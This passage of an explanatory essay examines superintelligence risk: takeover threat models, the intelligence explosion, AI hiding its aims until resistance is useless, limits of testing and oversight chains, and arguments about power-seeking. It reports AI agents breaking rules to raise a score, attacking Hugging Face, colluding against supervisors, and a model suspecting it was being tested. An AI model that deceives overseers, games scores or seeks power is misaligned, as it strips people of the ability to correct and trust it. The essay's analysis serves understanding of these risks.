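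The greatest degree of power described in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others combined. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how proponents of this idea expect it to happen. They expect AI to take over the work of AI research, which gives the leader a growing lead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and run factories that produce them in huge numbers. Examples include coordinated swarms of drones, cyberattacks that prevent an enemy from retaliating, and defences good enough to stop nuclear missiles. Eventually, the leader can disarm everyone else while losing little itself.

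Amadori and colleagues distinguish people who expect a state to hold this advantage from those who expect the state to lose control of its AI. In both cases, nuclear weapons are a serious obstacle, because a first strike would have to disable nearly all of them to succeed. An AI would have no cities to protect, but it would need power stations, data centres and spare parts. Until it had robots that could maintain them, a war that destroyed human industry would also destroy the AI.

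### Whether people could respond in time

Given enough time, people could probably respond to most of these threats. Much of the fear depends on an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

Whether this produces an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement makes the next one to find, and how much it speeds up the AI's research. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's capability takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, but also doubles the rate at which the AI does research. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before (1.5 ÷ 2). If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9, and ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 45 months. If each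 doubling needed 2.5 times as much research instead, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress would slow down.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that improvement would keep accelerating, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But the density doubled about 21 times over that period, so on average each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the last. If AI research were similar, and each improvement doubled the AI's research output, diminishing returns would be too weak to prevent an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about diminishing returns, but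 warns that the data are limited and the models simplified.

Bottlenecks may be a better reason for doubt. If people must do a tenth of the research, even infinitely fast AI can make research only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by dividing research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. In the model, a 1% improvement in technology reduces the human-only share by μ per cent. If μ is 1, the share halves each time the technology doubles, which doubles the maximum speed. If μ is 0.5, the technology has to improve fourfold to halve the share. The maximum speed may thus keep rising if AI learns the remaining tasks quickly enough.

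A shortage of computing power could be harder to overcome. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and better software can't supply more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that this would hold back progress if good ideas and experiments are strong complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the leading models grow, but nobody knows whether they do.

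In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* dismissed the intelligence explosion as a theoretical possibility that no one had observed in sixty years. But for nearly all of that time, no AI could do much AI research, so the absence of an explosion is weak evidence. By May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was writing in *Import AI 458* that people might soon be able to build a system capable of developing its own successor. Clark stands to gain if his company's technology seems momentous, but other evidence points the same way. METR's time horizons have grown rapidly since early 2025. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* judged that AI had not yet made research productive enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

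In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were nowhere near such self-improvement. That view now looks much weaker, but their position does not depend on it. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence even if it happened, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

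Factories and experiments are the clearest examples of such obstacles. A chip factory takes years to build, and cells in a laboratory take time to grow. If developing a weapon takes two years of thought and eight of testing and construction, an AI that did all the thinking in an instant would still need eight years. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists only two speakers who argued that physical constraints prevent a fast takeover, and ten who argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The physical argument deserves more attention, because it would still hold if superintelligence arrived tomorrow.

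A superintelligence could shorten the delay but probably could not eliminate it. It might choose better experiments, run more at once or replace some with simulations. It could also use existing factories, by hiring their owners or taking over their computers. The more it relied on people this way, the more of them could notice. So a takeover that needs new industry would probably take years, while one that needs only existing weapons and networks could be much quicker.

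People can't start to respond until they realise there is a conflict. Bostrom expects a hostile AI to hide its aims while it prepares. It would behave well, plan, and escape human control if it needed to, and would act openly only once resistance was useless. An AI doesn't have to be malicious to do this, because almost any goal that people would oppose gives it a reason to wait until they can't stop it.

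Good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI is safe if it can hide its aims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, and that a hostile system reveals its hostility in 1% of tests. If it passes 300 tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.5%. If a hostile system would never reveal its hostility, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. Testing is therefore less useful for systems that are better at hiding their aims, which are the ones people have most reason to fear.

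This is also a reason to expect some warning. An AI would probably be clumsy before it was subtle, so the first hostile systems might act too early and fail. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning of this kind, although OpenAI only realised afterwards what its agents had done. Warnings help only if people act on them, and an intelligence explosion could leave little time to do so before subtler systems appeared.

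People might also have other AIs on their side. If several developers were close behind the leader, a hostile superintelligence would face opponents nearly as capable as itself. How close they stayed would depend on whether progress was accelerating. In the example where each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, a follower three months behind starts at a disadvantage of about 19%. By the time the leader completes its tenth doubling, the same three-month lag is a sixfold gap. If progress is slowing instead, the gap shrinks. Friendly AI is therefore a good defence only if the transition is gradual or the follower can steal or copy the leader's methods. The friendly AIs would also have to be loyal, and developers who had failed to make one system safe might have made the same mistake with the others.

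### No second try

People have learned to make most dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers study a crashed aircraft and change the design of the next one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that this method fails with superintelligence because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it. In their view, developers can recover from mistakes until an AI becomes capable of defeating humanity, but from then on the developers' methods have to work the first time.

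Yudkowsky and Soares think that practising on weaker systems helps developers less than it seems to, because an AI that would lose a fight with humans has a reason to cooperate, whatever its goals, and that reason disappears once it would win. No experiment can reproduce this change exactly, since it would be unsafe to test an AI that really had the chance to take over. Researchers can build convincing imitations, such as a simulated company that the AI could seize, but a capable system might recognise them as tests.

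The argument that there is no second try is much stronger if there is an intelligence explosion. If a system went from harmless to unbeatable within months, people would learn very little beforehand. If AI gained power gradually instead, there might be many partial failures, in which a system seized a company or a small country's power grid and people got it back, and each failure would teach them something about stronger systems. The physical limits on a takeover weaken the argument.

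Even a complete defeat by other humans need not be permanent, because dictators die, their heirs quarrel and their officials grow corrupt. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether even a state that won the race for superintelligence could stay internally stable. An AI ruler would lack some of these weaknesses, since it would not age, could keep backup copies of itself, and could run a police force that never changed sides. Its copies might diverge and fight one another, but the people they ruled would not necessarily benefit, just as the Incas did not get their empire back when the Spanish conquerors of Peru fell into civil war a few years after their victory.

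## Why a superintelligence would be hard to govern

A superintelligence could be hard to govern even if it cooperated with the people in charge. Suppose a country hands its health service over to one that has no wish to harm or rule people. The system assigns beds, orders medicines and designs new treatments, and the health minister answers for the results. To govern it, she has to direct it, check what it does and correct its mistakes.

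In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre hopes that a superintelligence could be safe, but he thinks people could no more control one than a fern could control General Motors. He distinguishes a system that is safe from one that is under control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children don't control them. Employees may disagree with their chief executive about politics and still follow orders.

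### What control requires

According to Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), people have meaningful control of an AI system only if they can understand it, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The table shows roughly how well each requirement is met at the three levels.

| Requirement | Narrow AI | General AI | Superintelligence |
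|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | People know the range of things it can do, if not the reason for each result | People can check samples of its work | People may depend on its own simplified account |
| Goal modification | Its makers can retrain or replace it | Its makers can retrain it but can't be sure what they have changed | The same doubt remains, and people may not know what goal to give it |
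| Behavioural boundaries | The task sets most of them | Permissions and sealed computers work imperfectly | Rules would have to cover actions that nobody has thought of |
| Decision override | Easy, unless the rules forbid it | Workable if the system waits for an answer | People could say no without knowing what they were refusing |
| Emergency shutdown | Easy but sometimes disruptive | Harder once there are many copies | Possibly ruinous if essential services depend on it |

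When people lose control of a narrow system, an institution is usually to blame. Australia's aged-care assessors can't override their algorithm because officials removed that option, which they could restore. With a superintelligence, a minister could have every legal power over the system and still be unable to use it well. Suppose the system proposes closing 40 small clinics. To decide sensibly whether to refuse, she needs to know what would happen if the clinics stayed open, and perhaps only the system can work that out. She will approve nearly everything if she trusts its answers, and will have to guess if she doesn't.

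Shutdown looks like the simplest requirement. An obedient system would presumably not resist it, but the minister could safely switch the system off only if hospitals had kept staff and equipment ready to take over, much as they keep generators for power cuts. Maintaining that backup would be expensive, though she wouldn't need to understand the machine to arrange it.

### Speed

*Control Inversion* compares the people in charge of a superintelligence to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. An hour-long meeting with her takes the company more than a working week.

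Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, finds the analogy "quite persuasive" and describes how such a company would react. The staff mean well, but they can't keep waiting for an executive who is slow and often away, so they develop procedures to bypass her and gradually come to make the decisions themselves.

If 1,000 decisions a week need her approval and each takes her five minutes, she can finish only nine, because the company's 40-hour week lasts 48 minutes for her. The staff must either leave the other 991 undecided or make them without her. Aguirre gives the example of a very fast worker told to invent a fusion reactor. The worker wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but an answer would take a very long time to arrive, so the worker will probably choose without one.

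The heads of large organisations already see only a tiny share of what goes on. A company with 50,000 staff does 50,000 hours of work for every hour its chief executive works, and boards of directors may meet only a few times a year. They manage by setting general rules, appointing people they trust and checking the results later. Unlike a person governing a much faster superintelligence, they can rely on appointees who work at about the same speed as the staff they supervise, and their organisation usually changes slowly enough for someone to notice a mistake before it has spread everywhere.

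Much of what a health service does is also limited by how fast physical work can be done. A hospital takes years to build, so the minister would have plenty of time to study the plans. Speed is a much bigger problem for work that happens entirely inside computers, such as financial trading or writing software.

For that kind of work, a law could make the system wait for approval, but waiting would take a larger share of the time as the system got faster. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which needs a day of work and a day for a person to approve it. Approval takes half of the 40 days. If the system works 50 times faster, the work takes less than half a day in total, and approval takes 98% of the time. A rival that skipped approval would finish about 50 times sooner. *Control Inversion* treats competition and the economic pressure to delegate as separate reasons to expect control to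 fail, and they seem more worrying than speed alone. People could keep a fast system under control if they were willing to wait, but companies and governments often give up precautions that are much less burdensome than this.

### Variety

A controller can also fall short because it has too few different responses. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described this limit in the 1950s in his law of requisite variety.

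Suppose 1,000 kinds of disturbance can affect the health service, and the minister has 10 possible responses. The simplest version of Ashby's law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes. Each outcome can then arise from at most 10 disturbances, one for each response, so the 1,000 disturbances lead to at least 100 different outcomes, however well she chooses. To get the same outcome every time, she would need 1,000 responses.

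A superintelligence would make this harder because it could do many things that no health service had done before, while the minister would have only about as many possible responses as before. Chin and colleagues treat requisite variety as one of four conditions for being in control. Their condition covers how often a controller can act as well as how strongly, so the slow executive would fail it too.

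Ashby's law limits human control less than it seems to, because its assumption that different situations need different responses is often false. A thermostat copes with open windows, cold nights and poor insulation by turning on the heating, which keeps the room at roughly the same temperature. An off switch is even simpler, since it shuts the system down in all 1,000 situations. People could keep control of a few things they cared about through broad responses, such as a spending limit or a ban on irreversible changes. They would not control the details, and a broad response could stop good treatments along with bad ones.

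### Skill

Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength, put a number on the disadvantage of being less skilled. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. A player rated 400 points below their opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. With an 800-point gap, it is about 1%.

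Supervising an AI can be difficult even if the system means no harm. Training often rewards an AI for work that its supervisors approve of, and some of that work may only look right, so training can make mistakes harder for supervisors to notice. Checking again doesn't necessarily help. If each check had an independent 9% chance of finding a mistake, 25 checks would find it about 91% of the time. But if the supervisor doesn't understand the subject, all 25 checks may miss it for the same reason.

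Checking can also be far easier than doing the work. Nobody needs to be as good at number theory as Claude to trust its November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Michael Rubinstein confirmed with computer checks. The minister could test a new blood-pressure drug in a clinical trial without knowing how the system designed it. She has no such test for a 30-year plan to reorganise the hospitals. By the time the results were in, it would be too late to choose another plan, and nobody would know how the alternatives would have turned out.

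### Whether anyone could prove it safe

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that a computer could not, even in principle, check a proof that a superintelligence is safe, even if it can check other proofs that no person could have found. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021, and people often cite it as proof that nobody could control a superintelligence.

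Their argument starts from the halting problem. The mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues then suppose that somebody has a perfect harm checker, which can determine whether any program will harm people. It would solve Turing's problem as follows:

1. Take any program, and call it A.
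2. Write a program B that runs A in isolation and, if A ever stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the harm checker about B. Since B does harm only if A stops, the answer also reveals whether A stops.

A program that could always tell whether another program would cause harm could also be used to tell whether any program will eventually halt. No procedure can do that for every program, so a perfect harm checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the same limit to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

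The proof is correct, but it has very little to do with superintelligence. It applies to any machine that can run arbitrary programs, including a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people use their phones without worrying, even though nobody has a formal guarantee that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles. They doubt that this confidence should extend to a superintelligence that learns and adapts. They may well be right, but that is a practical argument that doesn't follow from the theorem.

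The theorem also concerns a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A cautious checker could instead block every program it failed to prove safe. It would stop many harmless programs, so it wouldn't count as containment under the paper's definition, which requires the controller to let harmless programs run. But regulators do much the same when they refuse to license a drug for lack of evidence.

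The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues mention "busy beavers", which are tiny programs that write the most symbols possible for their size before they stop. No procedure can identify all of them. In 1989 programmers found the best five-state example known, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state programs were still unresolved when Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper. Volunteers in the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore sometimes solve individual cases of a problem that has no general solution. But this proof came 35 years after the 1989 discovery, even though the programs are tiny, which is discouraging for efforts to verify a superintelligence.

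It might be easier to design a system from the start so that its behavior can be proved correct. Engineers already do this for certain restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence couldn't work within such restrictions, because it would have to deal with the whole world to help with problems like poverty and epidemics. *Control Inversion*, however, allows that developers might be able to control a superintelligence if they used formally verified systems, took extreme care and expanded the systems' abilities gradually, though this would reverse nearly all their current priorities.

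A compromise would be to verify only a simple gate between the system and the world. The health service, for example, could use a small program that passed on only orders for approved medicines below a maximum dose. Engineers could plausibly prove that this program would never pass on anything else, however intelligent the system behind it was. They could not prove that the permitted orders amounted to good medical care, because nobody has defined good care precisely enough for such a proof.

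### Whether people could say what they want

Somebody also has to decide what the gate should allow. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Conitzer doubts that people could give sensible instructions to a system far more intelligent than themselves, even if it obeyed them perfectly. He illustrates this with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants.

In one scenario, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans carry on building because they have never learned anything about disease. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants. The ants could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if the humans tried to explain.

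Safer instructions make the humans less useful. If they are only allowed to give information, they can tell the ants where food is but can't explain infection to them. If they are only allowed to take actions that ants would recognise, they can lead an infected ant away from its colony but can't develop an antifungal drug.

The ants might do better to ask for whatever they would want if they understood everything humans understand. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work this out and concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so the ants end up living with the humans' theory of what ants want. Similarly, people who gave a superintelligence narrow instructions would lose much of the help it could offer, while broad instructions would let it decide what was good for them.

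The comparison with ants is partly unfair to people, because people can ask questions and state general wishes. They can tell a system not to kill them or lie to them without imagining every way it might do so. A superintelligence could also explain many of its plans in simpler terms. Conitzer accepts that people might be able to follow a system only somewhat ahead of them, given enough time and help. But he isn't confident that AI will stop there, and he suspects that many safety researchers have a weaker system in mind, such as one that is faster than people or better at engineering. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, which would be little improvement on the comparison with ants because those animals can't give people instructions either.

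### Legal penalties

Governments usually make powerful organisations behave by threatening to punish them. If a drug company could gain $10 million by hiding a side effect but would be fined $50 million if caught, it should expect to lose money by hiding it when the chance of being caught is above 20%. The threat works only if regulators can detect the offence, the company cares about money and the state can collect the fine.

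A superintelligence might not meet any of these conditions. Regulators who couldn't follow its work would detect fewer offences, and it might have no use for money. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that licensing, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and evade any attempt to restrain it, or manipulate officials. Threatening an obedient system with punishment would add nothing, because it would already follow orders.

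Some lawyers and politicians have suggested treating advanced AI systems as legal persons, so that courts could hold them responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider such a status for robots. Chesterman thinks legal personhood would currently weaken accountability, because manufacturers could blame the machine, and victims would gain nothing by suing a machine with no assets.

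He would rather keep the makers responsible, with strict duties to oversee their systems, make the code traceable and set money aside for possible harm. This seems right while human companies still run the systems, since their directors fear fines and prison. But a company can't lose more than it has. If one worth $500 billion caused $50 trillion of damage, it could pay for only 1%, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid the worst disasters.

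Chesterman also discusses outlawing the creation of self-aware or self-replicating machines. A ban would need international verification, and he warns that developers might move abroad or work in secret. A milder option would let AI systems act on people's behalf in areas such as trading and logistics, but always hold those people liable. These laws would all apply to humans, so they would be most useful before anyone built a superintelligence or put it in charge.

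### Governing companies and experts

People already govern many things they don't fully understand. Governments regulate large banks, though no minister knows everything that goes on inside one, and patients can refuse operations even if few could say whether the surgeon had chosen the right technique. Chin and colleagues likewise argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

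This is a good argument that control does not require complete understanding. A patient can judge whether the pain has gone without knowing any anatomy. Similarly, the minister could watch death rates, waiting times and complaints, and replace the system if these got worse.

But patients don't rely only on their own judgement. Other surgeons train, license and inspect the one who operates, and can give a second opinion. Chesterman points out that people can trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system may be opaque even to its makers. A bank's employees can explain what it did, and sometimes one of them reports the bank to the police. A superintelligence would have no peers able to check its work or explain its actions unless people built them.

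Results can also look good for years before something goes wrong. A hospital system might cut waiting times by using up its reserves of staff and medicines. Without someone who understood the work to warn her, the minister might see only the improvement until the next epidemic.

### AI systems as supervisors

Other AI systems could act as the missing colleagues. An AI supervisor could work as fast as the system it was watching and check all 1,000 decisions instead of nine. It could also choose from far more responses than a minister could. But people would still have to know they could trust the supervisor. One proposal is a chain in which people check a modest AI, which checks a somewhat stronger one, and so on.

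In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play oversight games against one another and estimated that oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability grows. In a simplified version of their model, the chance of success at each link in a chain of oversight follows the Elo formula, and every link has to succeed. The table applies this to a trusted AI overseeing a system 400 Elo points stronger. The overseer has a head start if checking is easier than getting a mistake past the checker, and a head start of 400 points would give an overseer 400 points weaker than the system an even chance.

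| Links in the chain | No head start | Head start of 400 points | Head start of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

Adding supervisors to a chain of oversight makes it less reliable unless work is easier to check than to do, and even then it helps only a little. How much easier the work is to check matters much more. Developers would therefore gain more from giving AI systems work that is easy to check than from adding supervisors. Mathematical proofs are far easier to check than to write, though a 30-year hospital plan may not be.

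The calculation treats the links as independent, which is optimistic if similar training gave the systems the same blind spots. The systems might also cooperate against their supervisors, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Even if every link held, the minister would be relying on reports from AI systems about other AI systems. She would know much more than she could find out alone, but she could check only the bottom of the chain herself.

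### Limiting autonomy by design

Aguirre would prefer not to build systems that need this much supervision. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he calls autonomy and control "almost antithetical" because control requires human input. A system that needs regular human instructions works at a human pace, so people can keep up with it.

He suggests that developers start with a problem and build only the capabilities needed to solve it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but narrow. A self-driving car needs a lot of autonomy but not much general intelligence, and a personal assistant needs to be general but not brilliant.

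The health service could use one system to read scans and another to predict how many beds it will need, and have a general assistant draft plans for people to consider. The minister would miss anything that only a single system with access to all the information could discover, but she would have no superintelligence to govern. This avoids the problem, which is good enough if everybody does it. But Aguirre acknowledges that the market mostly rewards companies for combining intelligence, generality and autonomy. The cost of computing gives them a slight incentive to build smaller, more specialised systems, but he thinks governments will have to provide the rest.

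Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has announced a team to build superintelligent systems that are subordinate, controllable and limited in scope, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 the company also published a draft code of conduct for its models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and completing tasks. It requires models to let people shut them down, and to leave a task unfinished if the only way to finish it is to get around a rule.

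These are sensible aims, and the rule about unfinished tasks addresses a real failing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke rules to get a better score. But when Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, and training a model to follow a code doesn't guarantee that it will. The code would also do little about the slow executive, because a system could accept every order to stop and still make thousands of decisions before anyone realised that an order was needed.

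Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025) reports an interview in which Suleyman promised that Microsoft would stop work on any system that might "run away from us". Microsoft can keep that promise only if it recognises such a system in time. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down.

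Developers and inspectors can look for this ability by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into these three kinds. Only an audit could give a warning before release, and it is useful only if the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment test. The model may have behaved as it would have outside a test, but the inspectors had less reason to be sure.

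## Whether a more capable AI has more reason to dominate people

An adult could easily take over a playground full of small children, but hardly any adult has a reason to. Arguments that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, or couldn't supervise one, are about what it could do, not whether it would have a reason to rule people. The answer to that second question may differ between a system slightly more capable than people and one far more capable.

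### Why many goals would favour power

The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is "instrumental convergence", the idea that a few things help with almost any goal. A machine can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. Money, information and computing power are useful whether its goal is to cure a disease or make paperclips. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since a system whose goal is to make paperclips will probably make fewer if its makers retrain it for something else. Bostrom concluded in 2012 that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these intermediate goals.

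That conclusion goes too fast, according to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many agents would pursue power.
3. Many agents would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that most people find ruling the world rather unappealing. An AI might likewise find power useful but be unwilling to do whatever it takes to get it.

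Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that power-seeking is the norm. The best-known theorem, by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), works by counting goals. In a simplified version of their example, a program can either shut down for good or enter a room where it can stay forever in any of three places, which makes four possible endings. If the endings get four different rewards at random, shutdown gets the highest only a quarter of the time, so a patient program will usually avoid it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such programs would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

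Thorstad accepts the theorem but not the conjecture. He argues that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and that counting possible goals is a poor way to predict which goals a real system will have. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If someone shuffled the values he attaches to these options, he would value a crime most in three-quarters of the possible orders. This doesn't mean he has a 75% chance of committing a crime, because he didn't get his values at random.

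He also shows that the counting can easily give the opposite result. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of 97 connected states. The program can never leave Dreamland, and in every state there it harmlessly counts sheep. The best reward now falls in Dreamland 97% of the time. If the counting argument is sound, designers can make most programs harmless by adding a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated program would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states doesn't matter, and the original argument for avoiding shutdown fails too.

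In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives the best reply to this criticism. He assumes that all we know about an agent's goals is that it has some and pursues them rationally, and he measures its power by the range of results it can bring about. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 50% chance, leaving the other two equally likely, and that more money would raise the 50% to 60%. The agent will want the money whichever outcome it prefers, and will accept some small risk to get it.

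Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one ability often means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to 50%, leaving the others at about 17% each. An agent that cares only about avoiding one disaster would prefer the first position, while an agent that wants only one result would prefer the second, because it offers a 50% chance instead of 33%. We therefore can't tell which position an agent would prefer without knowing something about its goals.

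Tarsney thinks the argument predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal has reason to seek that much power, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. In a world of many rivals, seeking power is risky and can rule out other attractive options, such as a quiet life. So the reason to seek power probably grows with capability, at least for a system that could gain near-absolute power.

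But this is power-to, not power over people. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

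Much therefore depends on what training produces. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong, as when a program rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. But he thinks training would have to go very badly wrong to produce an AI that tried to rule people. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. He also expects language models to understand instructions well enough to avoid the worst mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

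This is weak evidence about motives, because a system can answer a moral question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. But the general argument for power-seeking doesn't reveal much about motives either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, but concedes that knowing the direction of the resulting pressure without its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

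### The middle range

An AI that sought money or computing power might have no interest in ruling people. Bales gives two reasons it might want to. People's work could help it, and people left to themselves could switch it off or build a rival. These reasons apply only if people are useful or dangerous to the AI. A weak system can't rule people, while a very strong one can do their work better than they can, and they pose little threat to it. Active domination is therefore most likely at intermediate levels of capability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone".

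If AI improves gradually, it should pass through this zone. But Bales allows that the zone may not exist, because any system strong enough to rule people might already be too strong to need them. The zone is more likely to exist if an AI's abilities are uneven. For example, a system could be good enough at hacking and planning to seize power while still needing people to repair its power stations. Uneven abilities seem more realistic, given that AI has advanced much further in mathematics and programming than in physical work. The outcome is less clear with many AI systems, since those in the middle range might use stronger systems' labour instead of people's, or the strongest might decide what happened to everyone.

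How much an AI would demand of people also depends on the scope of its goals. An AI with very broad goals might work people as hard as it could and treat even slight interference as a threat worth suppressing. An AI with modest goals would have less reason to do either, but modest goals wouldn't fully protect people. If seizing control were easy enough, many systems with modest goals might agree to do it together and share the benefits. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will develop very broad goals. He guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

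His last condition is that force must work better than trade. Countries often buy what other countries make instead of invading them, because war is expensive even for the winner. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation, and people might have their own AI systems to help them. Matthew Barnett makes a related objection in a reply to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), arguing that taking over the world violently has downsides.

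However, trade protects people only while they have something to sell. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many countries can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one partner. Similarly, an AI that could buy the same work from other AIs would lose less by fighting people. Trade can also give one side power over the other. Critics say China gains power this way through its Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of lending and construction abroad. An AI that owned most of the world's businesses would have far more economic power than any lender.

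### A toy calculation

Some arbitrary numbers can illustrate how these conditions interact. Suppose that an AI values ruling people by force as follows:

net value = people's labour + threat removed − cost of force

The units are whatever the AI wants, and the figures are not estimates of anything real.

| Capability | People's labour | Threat removed | Cost of force | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
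| Low | 60 | 40 | 300 | −200 |
| Middle | 30 | 30 | 40 | +20 |
| High, if force is still fairly costly | 1 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| High, if force is nearly free | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

At low capability, people's labour is worth a lot, but the AI has no hope of taking it. At the middle level, the AI gains more from using force than it loses. At high capability, the total benefit of force has fallen from 60 to 2, so the AI still gains on balance only if its losses from using force have fallen from 40 at the middle level to below 2. Greater capability makes people less useful and less dangerous to the AI, but also easier to conquer, and whether the AI has more reason to dominate them depends on which of these changes is faster.

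Force can have a positive net value and still not be the best choice. Suppose that at the middle level the AI could hire the same people for 10, and that trading with them would remove half of the threat. Trade would then be worth 35 (30 + 15 − 10), compared with 20 for force. Force would have to cost less than 25 to beat trade.

The most an AI could gain from force at high capability is also very small. If it disliked harming people even slightly, by an amount worth 3, it would leave them alone at that level however easy force became. At the middle level, the same dislike would only reduce the gain from force from 20 to 17. Modest success in training an AI to care about people might therefore do more to counter this motive in a superintelligence than in a weaker system.

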